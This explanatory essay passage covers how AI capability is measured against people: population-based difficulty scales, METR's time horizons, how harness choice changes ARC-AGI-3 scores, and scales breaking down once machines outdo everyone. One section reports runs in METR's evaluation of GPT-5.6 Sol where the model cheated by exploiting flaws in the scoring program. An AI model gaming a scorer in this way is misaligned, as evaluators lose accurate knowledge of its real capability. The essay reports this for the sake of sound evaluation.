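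They also found that different scales need different bases. They estimated a base of about 32 for task length and about 5.1 for knowledge. With these bases, about 240 people in the world could do a level-5 task on the length scale, while about 2.3 million could answer a level-5 knowledge question. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so questions at higher levels were hardly any harder. For social understanding, questions at higher levels appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them for a good estimate.

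What "human level" means also depends on which people a machine is compared with. Romero and colleagues use the world's population, which includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. They point out that this makes the human level easier to reach than if they had used healthy, educated adults.

### Hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success.

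If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a model with a four-hour time horizon will complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

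This method gives people and models the same tasks and expresses difficulty in a unit that most people understand. But the hours measure how long people need, and the model may finish in minutes or run all night. If a person's mind ran a million times faster, their time horizon would stay the same unless the tasks had deadlines. A time horizon therefore leaves out speed, one of the main differences between us and a much faster mind.

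METR's method of measuring tasks by human time also doesn't equalise what the person and the model know beforehand. A programmer who has worked on a project for years can fix a fault much faster than an equally skilled newcomer, so the same fault may count as a short task or a long one depending on whom METR hires. A model may also be new to the project, but its training has covered far more code than any newcomer has read. Romero and colleagues consider human time a more meaningful standard than most benchmark averages, but they add that METR's human sample is very specific and that the method doesn't provide a common measure for different kinds of thinking.

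### Different scores for the same model

The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model from the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

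The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model has at each step. Astra got the lower score with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for models from every company. It got the higher score with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps as it works.

The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The score with the extra features may be closer to Astra's competence, because a model that loses track of what it has already tried can fail even if it could have worked out the rules. People also use their own memories during the test, and making them forget each move would not make it fairer. The extra features are like a notebook if they help with long tasks in general, but if they help only with these games, the developer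 has supplied part of the solution.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model might cheat, for example, by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores its work. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

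The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. METR had found in January that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take over 13 months. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and it regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Neither way of scoring shows whether the model could have done the task without cheating. Finding a flaw in a scoring program may take considerable skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. A model that cheats may also have been able to do the task properly. The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the test again to see what the model does when it can't cheat that way.

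### When a machine surpasses everyone

Scales based on human performance stop being useful once a machine is better than every person. With a base of 10, a question that only one of the world's 8 billion people could answer would be at level 9.9. A question that nobody could answer would have no level, because *p* would be zero. The scale therefore could not distinguish a machine slightly better than the best human from a far more capable one the size of a planet.

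Measuring by time extends further, because a task can take a very long time and still be within human ability. A task that took Genewein and colleagues' team of 20,000 experts the full ten years would be 400 million hours of work. But nobody can time a task until someone completes it, so problems that no human has solved have no measured time. Timing even three people on a task that takes a year would cost three years' salary.

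A machine that beats the best people at every task on an agreed list would still rank above them in the partial order, but the ranking wouldn't show by how much. Researchers could learn more by having machines compete with one another, as chess programs do, and using weaker programs to link the results to human players.

Testers could also handicap the machine until the best people can match it, by giving it less time, less information or a worse starting position. If a chess program started without a knight and still drew with the world champion, any chess player could understand the size of its lead. This method works only if people can do the task at all. If a machine understood a theory that nobody could learn, slowing it down would not make the contest even.
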